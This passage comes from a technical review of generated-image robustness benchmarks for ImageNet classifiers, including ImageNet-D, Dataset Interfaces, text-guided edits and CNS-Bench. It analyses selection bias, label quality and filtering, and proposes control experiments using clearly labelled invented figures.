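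Compression might erase those non-robust features if they are fine textures, but they could also be coarse. A generator may keep an object's usual background, pose or proportions when a prompt asks for a different shape, and a classifier can use all of these at low frequencies. The generator may also have ignored part of the prompt. Sato and colleagues didn't filter or compress the images, so we can't tell from their results which frequencies the classifiers used. They also had no matching photographs of real objects with the same features removed, which classifiers might recognise just as often.

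### Why training results don't settle the question

Adamkiewicz et al. and Singh et al. both changed the training images and tested on photographs. The fragile-detail hypothesis is about classifiers trained on photographs and tested on generated images, so the training results would support it only if a mismatch in fine detail had similar effects in both directions. The effects on overall accuracy are very different. Adamkiewicz et al. found that networks trained on photographs classify generated images fairly well, while networks trained on generated images classify photographs poorly.

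The autoencoder test could even imply that generated images are less sensitive to compression than photographs. If their fine detail doesn't match what a classifier learned from photographs, the classifier must recognise them mostly by coarse structure, which moderate compression leaves largely intact. Compressing a photograph, by contrast, removes fine detail that the classifier uses.

The hypothesis could still be right for strong compression. A classifier can usually recognize an object in a photograph from several cues, so if one is damaged it can use another. If fine detail is already unhelpful in a generated image, the classifier has fewer cues left when compression starts to damage the coarser ones. Generated images might then lose less accuracy than photographs at high JPEG quality and more at low quality. The decoder might also add exaggerated textures that strongly influence the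 classifier's prediction, in which case even light compression could affect accuracy. Adamkiewicz and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion images often had relatively more high-frequency content than photographs, so a loss of fine detail isn't the only possibility.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would apply compression to photographs and to reconstructions of the same photographs. Both versions show the same object in the same position, which avoids most of the problems of matching generated images to photographs. The procedure could be as follows:

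1. Choose photographs whose labels people have checked, and shrink them all to 512 by 512 pixels. Shrinking first limits the effect of the photographs' earlier JPEG compression.
2. Pass a copy of each photograph through the Stable Diffusion autoencoder without changing the latent.
3. Classify both versions with several networks trained on ordinary photographs.
4. Compress both versions at several JPEG qualities with the same encoder, and classify them again.

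The tester would then have four results for each photograph. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the extra loss for one photograph is

d = (R_before − R_after) − (P_before − P_after)

where R is the result for the reconstruction and P the result for the photograph. The average of d is the difference between the two accuracy drops. Its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of photographs. Because both versions come from the same photograph, this comparison should need fewer images than one between unrelated sets.

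The table gives invented results for 10,000 photographs, with a separate set of fully generated images for comparison.

| Invented example | Before compression (%) | After compression (%) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76 | 68 | 8 |
| Reconstructions | 74 | 63 | 11 |
| Fully generated images | 82 | 68 | 14 |

Compression lowers accuracy by 3 points more on the reconstructions than on the photographs. If the standard deviation of d were 0.45, the standard error would be 0.45 points and the 95% confidence interval about 2.1 to 3.9. The autoencoder would then make images more sensitive to compression, and could account for about half of the 6-point gap between photographs and fully generated images. The rest might come from different content, higher clean accuracy or the denoiser. Because the clean accuracies differ slightly, the tester should also repeat the calculation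 using only photographs that the classifier recognised before compression in both original and reconstructed form.

If the reconstructions and photographs had equal drops, the autoencoder would be an unlikely cause of any gap. The fragile-detail hypothesis could still hold, because a denoiser's latents differ from those of encoded photographs, and *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* identifies reliable high-frequency content in the latent as a key factor in good generation. A smaller drop for the reconstructions would suggest that the autoencoder had already removed or replaced the detail that photographs lose under compression.

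JPEG also adds visible edges between its blocks, so a larger drop for the reconstructions wouldn't prove that fine detail was responsible. The tester could check this by applying a low-pass filter to both versions instead of compressing them. If accuracy again fell more on the reconstructions, the classifier would probably be relying on fragile fine detail. If it fell more only under JPEG, the block edges would be a more likely cause.

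## A test set selected for difficulty: ImageNet-D

Compression is only one way to make an image hard to classify. In ImageNet-D, which Zhang and colleagues made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the difficulty lies in the scene itself: a bench stands in a swimming pool, or a plunger lies on a badminton court. Their headline result is that classifiers lose up to 60 points of accuracy between ImageNet photographs and these images. But they kept only images that four classifiers had already got wrong, so the drop partly reflects how they chose the images. (In 2022, Rusak and colleagues had given the name ImageNet-D to an unrelated set that includes paintings, clip art and sketches.)

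### From a large pool to 4,835 images

Zhang and colleagues started with the 113 object classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet. They took 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from Broden, a collection of labelled visual concepts. They then generated images for all 61,811 pairings of a class with a background, texture or material.

They then ran four classifiers on the pool and kept an image only if all four misclassified it. These surrogate models stand in for the models that people will test later. Three were versions of CLIP (ViT-L/14, the same network at a higher resolution, and a ResNet-50), and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50. In trials with one to eight surrogates, each addition made the surviving images harder for other models, but the effect weakened beyond four. Finally, people removed images that were unclear or didn't show the right object. That left 4,835 images: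 3,764 with unusual backgrounds, 498 with unusual textures and 573 with unusual materials.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already applied this method to real images. It introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 images that ImageNet classifiers misclassify. The images had to come from large online collections because the original ImageNet test set was too small to supply hard images for every class. A generator removes that limit because it can produce images until enough of them cause failures.

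### CLIP found the pool easy

Before selection, CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 95.79% of the background images correctly, 94.02% of the texture images and 93.75% of the material images. Although these generated images show objects with odd backgrounds, textures or materials, CLIP did about 20 points better on them than on ImageNet photographs, where its accuracy was 74.64%. Its accuracy on ObjectNet was 66.91%.

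Much of this advantage probably comes from the match between prompts and class names that Marwood and colleagues identified. The match is a little looser here, because CLIP classified the images with plain prompts such as "A photo of a backpack", and Stable Diffusion 2.1 encodes its prompts with OpenCLIP, a separately trained reproduction of CLIP.

Problems with ImageNet's labels also lower the accuracy measured on it. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 validation photographs from 625 classes. They found objects from more than one ImageNet class in 38% of the photographs and no ImageNet object in 4%. They rejected the original label for about 14%, including that 4%. A picture generated from a short prompt is less likely to include an object from another class. Still, the new labels raised the accuracy of SigLIP,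 a model similar to CLIP, only from 82.4% to 86.5%, so bad labels probably explain just a few of the 20 points.

Another possible reason is that generators draw each class more uniformly. Adamkiewicz and colleagues suggest that generated images fall into more clearly separated classes than photographs do, since networks trained on one generator's images usually classify new images from it very well. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model behind ImageNet-D, is the exception among their thirteen generators. A network trained on its images classified only 51.6% of new ones correctly, so this explanation is doubtful for ImageNet-D.

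The odd backgrounds and materials did not make the unfiltered pool hard for CLIP ViT-L/14. The model scores 0% on ImageNet-D only because Zhang and colleagues removed every image it classified correctly.

### Results after selection

The table gives results for nine of the models in the paper and its supplement. MiniGPT-4 and the two LLaVA models, which answer questions about images in words, had an easier task because they chose between only two classes.

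| Model | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) | Drop from ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.66 | 32.34 | 12.64 | 55.02 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.18 | 34.41 | 14.40 | 54.78 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14 | 34.79 | 12.00 | 60.14 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.48 | 42.89 | 21.96 | 40.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06 | 43.67 | 21.61 | 42.45 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 54.87 | 21.90 | 46.05 |
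| LLaVA | 79.32 | 76.02 | 49.65 | 29.67 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08 | 78.66 | 71.95 | 17.13 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 77.57 | 71.96 | 16.81 |

The scores in the ImageNet column are lower than usual. In a separate comparison in the same paper, a standard ResNet-50 scores 65.82%, while Hendrycks and Dietterich report 76.1%. This difference suggests that Zhang and colleagues used only photographs of the 113 classes.

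Across all 25 models, higher accuracy on ImageNet tends to go with higher accuracy on ImageNet-D. The three CLIP models are an exception. CLIP ViT-B/16 leads the other two by more than 11 points on ObjectNet, but all three score about 22% on ImageNet-D. ViT-B/16 may have lost its lead because it resembles the two ViT-L/14 surrogates and so would share more of their mistakes.

The CLIP models still do better than networks trained on ImageNet, and better than their ImageNet accuracy would predict (an advantage called effective robustness). Some of that lead may come from the match between prompts and class names. Zhang and colleagues don't report the ImageNet-trained networks' accuracy on the pool of images before selection, so it is unclear how much of ResNet-101's 55-point drop was already present there.

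### What selection does by itself

Selecting failures lowers accuracy even when the images are ordinary. Suppose a set of 1,000 ordinary photographs contains 700 easy ones, which any model gets right 95% of the time, and 300 hard ones, which any model gets right 30% of the time. Within each group, the models make their mistakes independently. Average accuracy is 75.5%. If a tester keeps only the photographs that one surrogate model misclassifies, about 35 easy and 210 hard ones remain, and a new model scores 39%. If the tester keeps only those that all four of a set of surrogates misclassify, practically all the remaining photographs are hard, and the new model scores 30%. This is a drop of about 45 points, although the photographs still have their original backgrounds. Adding more surrogates would hardly lower accuracy further, much as Zhang and colleagues found in their trials.

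They also ran this experiment on real data. They applied the same selection to ImageNet photographs, keeping those that the surrogates all misclassified.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs (%) | ImageNet photographs the surrogates failed (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

All three models do worse on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D. For CLIP ViT-B/16, selection alone lowers accuracy by 57 points, while moving to ImageNet-D lowers it by 46. The size of the drop on ImageNet-D is therefore not evidence that unusual backgrounds, textures or materials are hard for these models. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that another filtering method also made the ImageNet validation photographs much harder.

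However, the control doesn't show that photographs are harder than generated images. A classifier that correctly names the object in a mislabelled photograph is counted as failing, so selecting for failures also selects mislabelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues describe human checks for ImageNet-D but none for the selected photographs. The data support their modest conclusion that failures on generated images carry over to new models about as well as failures on photographs do.

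### Whether the surrogates bias the comparison

A fair test should be hard for every model, including those unrelated to the surrogates. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models in turn to remove easy questions from four language test sets, then tested all the models on what was left. Scores fell for nearly all of them. On one task, where most had scored 80 to 90%, none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering, and a model usually fell several places when the filter came from the same pretrained network.

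ImageNet-D's three CLIP surrogates create the same risk. LLaVA takes its image features from CLIP ViT-L/14, and LLaVA-1.5 takes them from the higher-resolution version. Zhang and colleagues treat both as new models, but each uses features from a network that misclassified every image in the set. A shared encoder doesn't determine performance by itself, though, because LLaVA-1.5 does as well as MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder.

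Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several varied models might reduce the unfairness. ImageNet-D partly does this by requiring four surrogates to fail, though a more varied set would have been better.

### The two-option question

Zhang and colleagues asked MiniGPT-4 and the LLaVA models to name the main object in each image, choosing between the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely. Random guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA's 49.65% on ImageNet-D is no better than chance, even though it is more than twice the score of any CLIP model in the table.

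One way to allow for guessing is to assume that a model knows the answer for a share k of the images and picks at random for the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus 1. For MiniGPT-4, k falls from 77.5% on ImageNet to 43.9% on ImageNet-D, a drop of 34 points. This is twice the published 17-point drop in accuracy, so MiniGPT-4 is probably less robust relative to the ordinary classifiers than the published figures suggest.

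The wrong option is also harder to rule out on ImageNet-D. For every image in the set, CLIP scored at least one wrong class above the right one, and the model being tested is given the highest-scoring wrong class as an option. On ImageNet, CLIP classified about three-quarters of images correctly, so the wrong option was usually the class it ranked second. This difference could have a large effect. In tests with four options, Kisel and colleagues found that accuracy was 10 to 15% lower when the wrong options were classes that another classifier often confused with the right one than when they were random. Part of MiniGPT-4's drop may therefore come from the choice of wrong option and not from the images.

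### What the human check tested

Human checking is essential because selecting the images that all four surrogate models fail on concentrates the generator's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 generated images don't show the requested class. If all four surrogates fail on 900 of these and on 2,000 of the others, the share of mislabeled images rises from 1% before selection to 31% after it.

Graduate students checked the images first. To measure label quality on a sample, Zhang and colleagues then asked ten Mechanical Turk workers per image whether they could recognise the named object and whether the object shown could be used as the named object. Each task of up to 20 images included an obvious example of the class, an obvious non-example and two repeated images, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. The 679 workers who passed completed 1,540 tasks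 and reached 91.09% agreement.

This is good evidence that most of the labels are acceptable, and ImageNet's own annotators also voted on whether an image showed a class they were given. But it doesn't measure how well people would do on the classifiers' task. Someone who reads "ladle" and then sees an oddly painted ladle only has to confirm the label, while a classifier has to choose it over every other class. In a fair comparison, people would pick from the same list of classes without a hint.

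The question about use also allows objects that fit two classes. For example, a large mixing bowl can serve as a bucket, but ImageNet has a separate class for mixing bowls, and a classifier that chose that class would be marked wrong. Phang and colleagues found that keeping only the items that models get wrong favours disputed items like these, which annotators had labelled less consistently.

The paper doesn't precisely define its 91% agreement figure. If it means that 9% of the labels are wrong, those labels could account for nearly a third of MiniGPT-4's errors, but they would barely matter for ResNet-101, which misses 87% of the images.

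### Fine-tuning on easy generated images

One experiment helps to separate the effect of unusual objects from the effect of unfamiliar generated images. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 for ten more epochs (passes through the training data), both on ImageNet plus extra images. One version received 111,098 extra ImageNet photographs. The other received the same number of generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly, with the same number per class.

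| Extra training images | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
| Photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| Easy generated images | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

The generated images raised accuracy by 19.3 points on ImageNet-D but only 4.6 on ObjectNet. Extra photographs raised ObjectNet accuracy by 3.3 points, so the generated images improved on them by 1.3 points there, compared with 17.5 on ImageNet-D. If the network had mainly learned to cope with unusual scenes, one would expect a bigger gain on ObjectNet, which shows real objects in varied rooms and positions.

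Much of ImageNet-D's difficulty for this network therefore seems to come from features its images share with others from the same pool. These could be the way Stable Diffusion draws each object, or the backgrounds and materials, since both sets use the same list. That list includes backgrounds such as wheat fields and swimming pools, which ObjectNet lacks. Training a third version of the network on generated images without any of the 547 nuisances would separate the two explanations. If ImageNet-D accuracy still rose to about 28%, the backgrounds and materials would have contributed little.

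### Does ImageNet-C miss real robustness?

Zhang and colleagues also tested four ways of altering training images that are known to reduce errors on ImageNet-C. DeepAugment lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 81.74 to 70.31, but the model's accuracy on ImageNet-D fell from 10.22% to 9.37%. AugMix lowered the error to 74.7 and the accuracy to 8.75%. The other two methods didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like ImageNet-C don't accurately represent real robustness in their setting.

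The results show that a classifier can resist noise and blur without resisting strange scenes. They can't show which of the two benchmarks is closer to real robustness, because neither consists of unaltered photographs. Augmentation did better on real images. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix made a ResNet-50 clearly more accurate.

ImageNet-D is also poorly suited to comparing these networks. All five are ResNet-50s, and so was one of the surrogates, which scores zero by design. The baseline's 10.22% implies that its weights differed from the surrogate's, but it probably shares many of the surrogate's mistakes. This effect can be strong. For ImageNet-A, which was selected using a ResNet-50, *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) lists a ResNet-50 at 0.00% and a ResNet-152 at 9.68%. On ImageNet-D, the gaps between the baseline and the augmented networks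 are 6 to 71 images out of 4,835. The set would miss an improvement on moderately difficult scenes because it excludes most of them. Running the same five networks on the unselected pool would test the claim better.

### The case for the benchmark, and what newer models would need

The method works well for finding failures. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), discussing ImageNet-A, counts failures as transferring if an unseen model does no better on average than the model used for filtering. ImageNet-D doesn't meet that strict standard, but its failures do carry over to models that had no part in the selection. VGG, DenseNet and vision transformer networks all score below 15%. The mistakes can also be informative. CLIP labels the bench in the pool as swimming trunks and the plunger on the badminton court as a tennis racket, so it seems to rely on the surroundings. Such errors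 are rare, given the 95.79% accuracy on the image pool, but a developer may still want to see them.

The set can also show where different improvements help. Zhang and colleagues found that newer designs such as ConvNeXt did better on the unusual backgrounds but not on the textures or materials, while pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet helped with all three.

ImageNet-D has limits that a larger set of the same kind would share. Dünkel and colleagues point out that in earlier generated benchmarks a shift is either present or absent, so a tester can't measure how much of it a classifier tolerates. They add that checking images by hand is hard to scale, and their own benchmark removes out-of-class images automatically. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023), which uses pretrained models to judge generated test images, concedes that its scores inherit biases from both the generator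 and the pretrained models, but considers this preferable to the biases of a fixed dataset. ImageNet-D is open to both kinds of bias, because it is a fixed dataset that depends on one generator and four older classifiers.

A brief search of the literature and the project page found no ImageNet-D results for models released in 2025 or 2026. The newest model in the paper, LLaVA-NeXT, scored 72.9% with one language model and 64.76% with a larger one. This gap suggests that scores on the two-option question depend on the language model as well as on vision, so even results for LLaVA-NeXT's successors would be hard to interpret.

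Kisel and colleagues used a better format, giving models all 1,000 ImageNet class names and matching any answer outside the list to the nearest name on it. On their ImageNet photographs with the original labels, Qwen3-VL, released in 2025, scored 66.7% and GPT-4o scored 76.4%. A new test of ImageNet-D could use the same format for its classes and include the unselected pool. It would show whether recent models still fail on the images CLIP failed on, and how often they fail on unusual scenes in general.

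## Generated shifts of graded strength and their comparison with real photographs

ImageNet-D uses ordinary photographs as its baseline. Other researchers compare the shifted images with unshifted images that match them more closely, either images of the same classes from the same generator or the same image before an edit. Any weakness that lowers accuracy equally on both sets then doesn't affect the measured difference in accuracy between them.

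### A learned word for each class

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, used Stable Diffusion to build a robustness test for ImageNet classifiers. They generated base images of each class from a plain prompt, then generated shifted images by adding a phrase such as "in the snow" or "at night" to that prompt. For each of 23 shifts, they compared a model's average accuracy on the shifted images with its accuracy on base images of the same classes.

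Class names are unreliable prompts, as Marwood and colleagues found, so Vendrow and colleagues replaced them with learned words. The method, textual inversion, comes from *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022). It works as follows:

1. The researcher adds a new word, S, to the generator's vocabulary and gives it an adjustable vector, v.
2. The training program repeats the denoiser's original training task on photographs of the class, with the prompt "a photo of a S".
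3. The program adjusts v to reduce the denoiser's error and leaves every other number in the generator unchanged.
4. After 3,000 such steps, the researcher can use S in any prompt, for example "a photo of a S in the grass".

The new word should then represent the class as it appears in ImageNet's photographs. For example, ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, but Stable Diffusion generates mostly empty ones for the prompt "plate". The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on generated plates.

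| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Class name, in the grass | 2 |
| Learned word, no shift | 90 |
| Learned word, in the grass | 75 |
| Learned word, empty plate | 6 |

A tester who generated plates from the class name might conclude that grass greatly lowers the classifier's accuracy, when most of the drop comes from the missing food. Matching images without grass would have exposed this mistake, because accuracy on them is also low. But they couldn't have shown the effect of grass, because accuracy could hardly fall further.

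Vendrow and colleagues also photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass. They report that the ResNet-50's predictions confirm that the drop in accuracy occurs because the plates are empty. These are a few photographs of one class, so they support this explanation but can't verify that grass lowers accuracy by 15 points.

Pairing also doesn't guarantee that only the requested feature changes. A plate in the grass might hold picnic food, for example. The automatic filter may also make the measured drops too small, because it selected shifted images more strictly than their base images. Vendrow and colleagues removed generated images whose CLIP features were too far from the caption "a photo of a [class]", with the limit set so that a fifth of ImageNet's validation photographs would fail. Shifted images also had to match a caption describing the shift. About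 93% of the base images passed, compared with 73% of those in snow, 48% of those in rain and 30% of those that added a person.

Two shifts with a similar average drop in accuracy can affect models differently. Vendrow and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on base images and fitted a line. "In the water" and "studio lighting" lowered accuracy by a similar amount on average, but the slope was steeper for water, so a given increase in base accuracy came with a larger increase on the water images than on the studio-lighting images.

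### Editing real photographs

Mofayezi and Medghalchi (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions*, paired images more closely by editing 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs with null-text inversion. This method runs the denoising process backwards to find noise from which the generator can rebuild the photograph. Strong guidance would normally pull the rebuilt image away from the original, so the method adjusts the vector for the empty prompt at every step to keep the two close. A new prompt, such as "a [class] in the fog", then changes the described feature while most of the picture stays the same.

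The table shows accuracy for four of the 24 models and four of the five kinds of edit.

| Model | Original (%) | Context (%) | Weather (%) | Colour (%) | Drawing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 60.7 | 58.1 | 55.0 | 40.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.2 | 69.3 | 67.4 | 61.1 | 50.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 82.1 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 65.7 | 50.8 |
| Swin-B | 82.5 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 63.7 | 47.7 |

Each edited image starts from a known photograph, so differences in composition matter much less than between two separate sets. But the edited image has passed through Stable Diffusion and the original has not, so the 15.2 points that ResNet-50 loses under weather edits may include a loss from the reconstruction alone. Testing the classifier on photographs reconstructed with their original descriptions and no edit would measure that loss. Mofayezi and Medghalchi report no such control.

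They also used no manual labelling, so some edits may have changed the class. Colour edits reduced the accuracy of every model in the table more than weather or context edits did, which is surprising for such a simple change. This is possibly because colour defines some classes. ImageNet has a class for Granny Smith apples, which are green, so a classifier is correct not to give that label to a red apple. Conversely, a failed edit may leave the photograph nearly unchanged, which would make the measured drop too small.

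Several later methods edit real images in similar ways. *LANCE* (2023) uses a language model to alter a photograph's caption, then edits the photograph to match. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) changes one feature at a time, such as the colour of the car ahead in a driving scene, then searches for features that the failures share.

### How CNS-Bench strengthens a shift

Adding the word "snow" to a prompt gives little control over how much snow appears and can change the whole layout of the picture. To strengthen shifts gradually in CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues added small trained adapters to Stable Diffusion 2.0.

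An adapter is a compact set of changes to the generator's weights. If θ stands for the original weights and A for the adapter, the generator runs with

θ + s · A

where s is the scale. At s = 0 the image has no added shift, and a larger s should make the shift stronger. In training, the adapter learns to push the generator's output towards what it would produce if the prompt also mentioned the shift. Each class has its own adapter for each shift, because snow looks different on a school bus and on a fox. That makes 1,400 adapters for 100 classes and 14 shifts, which took about 2,000 hours of processor time to train.

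To generate a series, Dünkel and colleagues keep the random seed fixed and raise s from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. They switch the adapter off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the layout forms, so the object stays in roughly the same place as the shift gets stronger. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo. The other six are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm.

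They also used textual inversion to bring the unshifted images closer to ImageNet. On 100 randomly chosen classes, it lowered the FID from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 68% to 74%, though a gap remained.

After filtering, a ResNet-50 correctly classifies 91% of the unshifted images in CNS-Bench, compared with 80.2% of ImageNet's validation photographs. The choice of classes explains some of this difference. In a test of snow and cartoon shifts, Dünkel and colleagues found that accuracy before the shift was higher on their 100 classes than on all 1,000, but that the average drop was similar. The drops in CNS-Bench are therefore better evidence of robustness than the accuracies.

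### Removing out-of-class images

An adapter that adds snow to an image can destroy the object when applied too strongly. To measure how often this happens, Dünkel and colleagues generated snow and cartoon series for 100 classes and discarded those whose unshifted image was already doubtful. Classifiers and a CLIP check approved the easy images, and two people examined each of the remaining 2,700 or so. The share of images that did not qualify as the right class was 2% at scale 1, 8% at scale 1.5, 16% at scale 2 and 29% at scale 2.5. Unless such images are filtered out, measured accuracy would fall as scale increases even for a perfect classifier.

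The simplest filter removes images whose CLIP features don't match the caption "A picture of a [class]". It removed 90% of the out-of-class images in the labelled set, but also 36% of the valid ones. Those valid images tended to be hard for classifiers too, so removing them made the accuracy drop look smaller.

Dünkel and colleagues combined four checks to filter out out-of-class images. Two compare the image with captions, one naming only the class and the other also naming the shift. The other two compare the shifted image with its unshifted version, using features from CLIP and DINOv2. The filter removes an image if it fails at least two checks. It removed 88% of the out-of-class images and only 12% of the valid ones.

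An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on unshifted images. Of 1,000 images generated at a strong scale, 200 are out of class, 500 are valid and easy, and 300 are valid and hard. The classifier gets all of the out-of-class images wrong, along with 5% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. The two filters remove the shares given above, and nearly three-quarters of the valid images they remove are hard.

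| Invented example | Images left | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images only (the true result) | 800 | 78.1 | 11.9 |
| No filter | 1,000 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| CLIP-only filter | 532 | 83.6 | 6.4 |
| Four-check filter | 728 | 77.7 | 12.3 |

Without a filter, the drop is more than twice its true size, and with the CLIP-only filter it is about half its true size. The four-check filter comes close partly because its two errors cancel. Leaving in some out-of-class images lowers accuracy, while removing some hard images raises it. Dünkel and colleagues also found that a real ResNet-50's accuracy drops on the four-check set were close to those on the human-labelled set.

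The published test set keeps a series only if it is valid at every scale. Of 420,000 generated images, 192,168 remain, or 32,028 at each of the six scales. The scales are comparable because each contains the same series, but the rule probably favours objects that stay recognisable under a strong shift. In a random sample of 300 images, human checkers rejected three.

The filter may also give some of the tested classifiers an advantage. It keeps images whose CLIP and DINOv2 features stay close to those of the unshifted version, and Dünkel and colleagues then test CLIP and DINOv2 models on these images. None of the filter's networks was trained on ImageNet, so ordinary ImageNet classifiers do not get a similar advantage.

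### Rankings that change with strength

The table gives accuracy averaged over the 14 shifts for five of the more than 40 models.

| Model | Scale 0 (%) | Scale 1 (%) | Scale 1.5 (%) | Scale 2 (%) | Scale 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 81 |
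| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |

CLIP ViT-B/16 ties for last place on unshifted images but comes first at scales 2 and 2.5. It would rank below ConvNeXt-B in a test at scale 1 alone and above it in a test at scale 2.5 alone. The filter's use of CLIP may explain some of this change, but rankings also change among models unconnected to CLIP. Under the painting shift, Dünkel and colleagues found that the ordinary ViT had the smallest accuracy drop of the compared designs at a low scale but did worse than the others at high scales. Under the cartoon shift, the order was the same at every scale.

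Graded images also show the shift strength at which each model fails. Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point as the lowest scale at which a classifier misclassifies a particular image. Failures accumulate gradually under snow, whereas many occur at about scale 1.5 under the cartoon shift. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may start to predict "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. That label is arguably correct for a cartoon drawing of a fox, so some of these failures may be weak evidence of poor robustness.

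Even when results are summarized over all scales, the ranking of models depends on how one adjusts for clean accuracy. DeiT3-B is more robust than ConvNeXt-B by relative corruption error, which divides a model's drop in accuracy by AlexNet's (0.61 against 0.69, where lower is better). But ConvNeXt did better when Dünkel and colleagues subtracted the accuracy under shift that each model's clean accuracy predicts.

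### A check against real weather

For a comparison with photographs, Dünkel and colleagues used a dataset that Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) collected from the web for *OOD-CV*. It covers ten kinds of object, including cars, boats and chairs, and five nuisances: shape, pose, texture, context and weather. Zhao and colleagues searched for unusual combinations, then manually removed pictures with more than one nuisance. Their ResNet-50 scored 85.2% on ordinary photographs and 69.2% on those with unusual weather, the largest drop of the five.

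Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the dataset's training photographs and tested it on the real weather photographs and on new generated series of the same ten classes, with scales up to 3. On the generated images, accuracy stayed at about 95% up to scale 1.5. Accuracy began to fall at scale 2, most steeply for fog, but remained higher than on the real photographs.

The dataset labels these photographs only as "weather", so Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort them into snow, fog and rain. They checked the sorting by eye and found that it agreed with human perception.

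| Real photographs | Images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3 |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2 |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5 |
| Unknown | 129 | 66.7 |
| All weather | 500 | 68.4 |

Fog has the lowest accuracy here too, but with 24 photographs the standard error is about 10 points, so this is weak confirmation at best. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later enlarged the weather set to 1,282 labelled objects, which would allow a more precise comparison.

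### Extra nuisances or mild weather

Dünkel and colleagues suggest that accuracy is lower on the real photographs because they contain nuisances besides weather. They mention image quality, size and noise, and show examples in which the object is partly hidden or outside the frame. If they are right, the generated series give the better estimate of how weather alone affects accuracy.

Some of the gap seems unrelated to weather. At low scales, accuracy is about 27 points higher on the generated images than on the real weather photographs. But Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 85.2% on ordinary photographs, about 10 points below the score on generated images. The two networks were trained differently, but their scores on real weather differ by less than a point, so the comparison is probably fair. If so, more than a third of the gap would exist in clear weather. The rest would come from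 weather, which lowers accuracy by about 16 points on real photographs but barely lowers it on generated images up to scale 1.5.

Hidden nuisances could explain part of that drop, because their effects can compound. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 73.8% on unusual poses and 49.8% on unusual poses in unusual weather. If a fifth of the weather photographs also had an unusual pose that the manual check missed, accuracy on the others would have to be about 74% to give the observed average of 69.2%, and weather alone would lower accuracy by 11 points instead of 16. For weather alone to have no effect, about 45% of the photographs would need an unusual pose as well. That seems unlikely after a manual check for this problem, although poor image quality may be easier to miss than an odd pose.

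Alternatively, the generated weather may be too mild. In CNS-Bench, human checkers could clearly identify the shift in only 24% of images at scale 1 and 49% at scale 1.5, compared with 76% at scale 2 and 84% at scale 2.5. A flat accuracy curve up to scale 1.5 is unsurprising if half the images at that scale have no obvious shift. On the main test set, ResNet-50 loses 6 points of accuracy at scale 1.5. If the whole loss came from images with a visible shift, accuracy on those images would fall by about 12 points.

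These percentages may understate how strong the weather was in the comparison with real photographs, because Dünkel and colleagues kept the adapter on for more of the denoising steps there (85% instead of 75%). They report that CLIP identified the weather in their generated images almost perfectly but labelled 129 of the 500 real photographs "unknown". The generated weather may therefore be too clean as well as too mild, in that it is easy to recognise but does little to obscure the object.

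The method fixes the layout before the snow appears, so the object usually stays large and visible. Real snow can bury the wheels of a car, and fog can make a photograph of a boat grey and blurred. Dünkel and colleagues treat poor image quality as a separate nuisance, but in such a photograph the weather causes it. A researcher who wants to isolate the visual effect of falling snow should hold image quality constant, while a developer who wants to know how often a classifier will fail in winter should let it vary.

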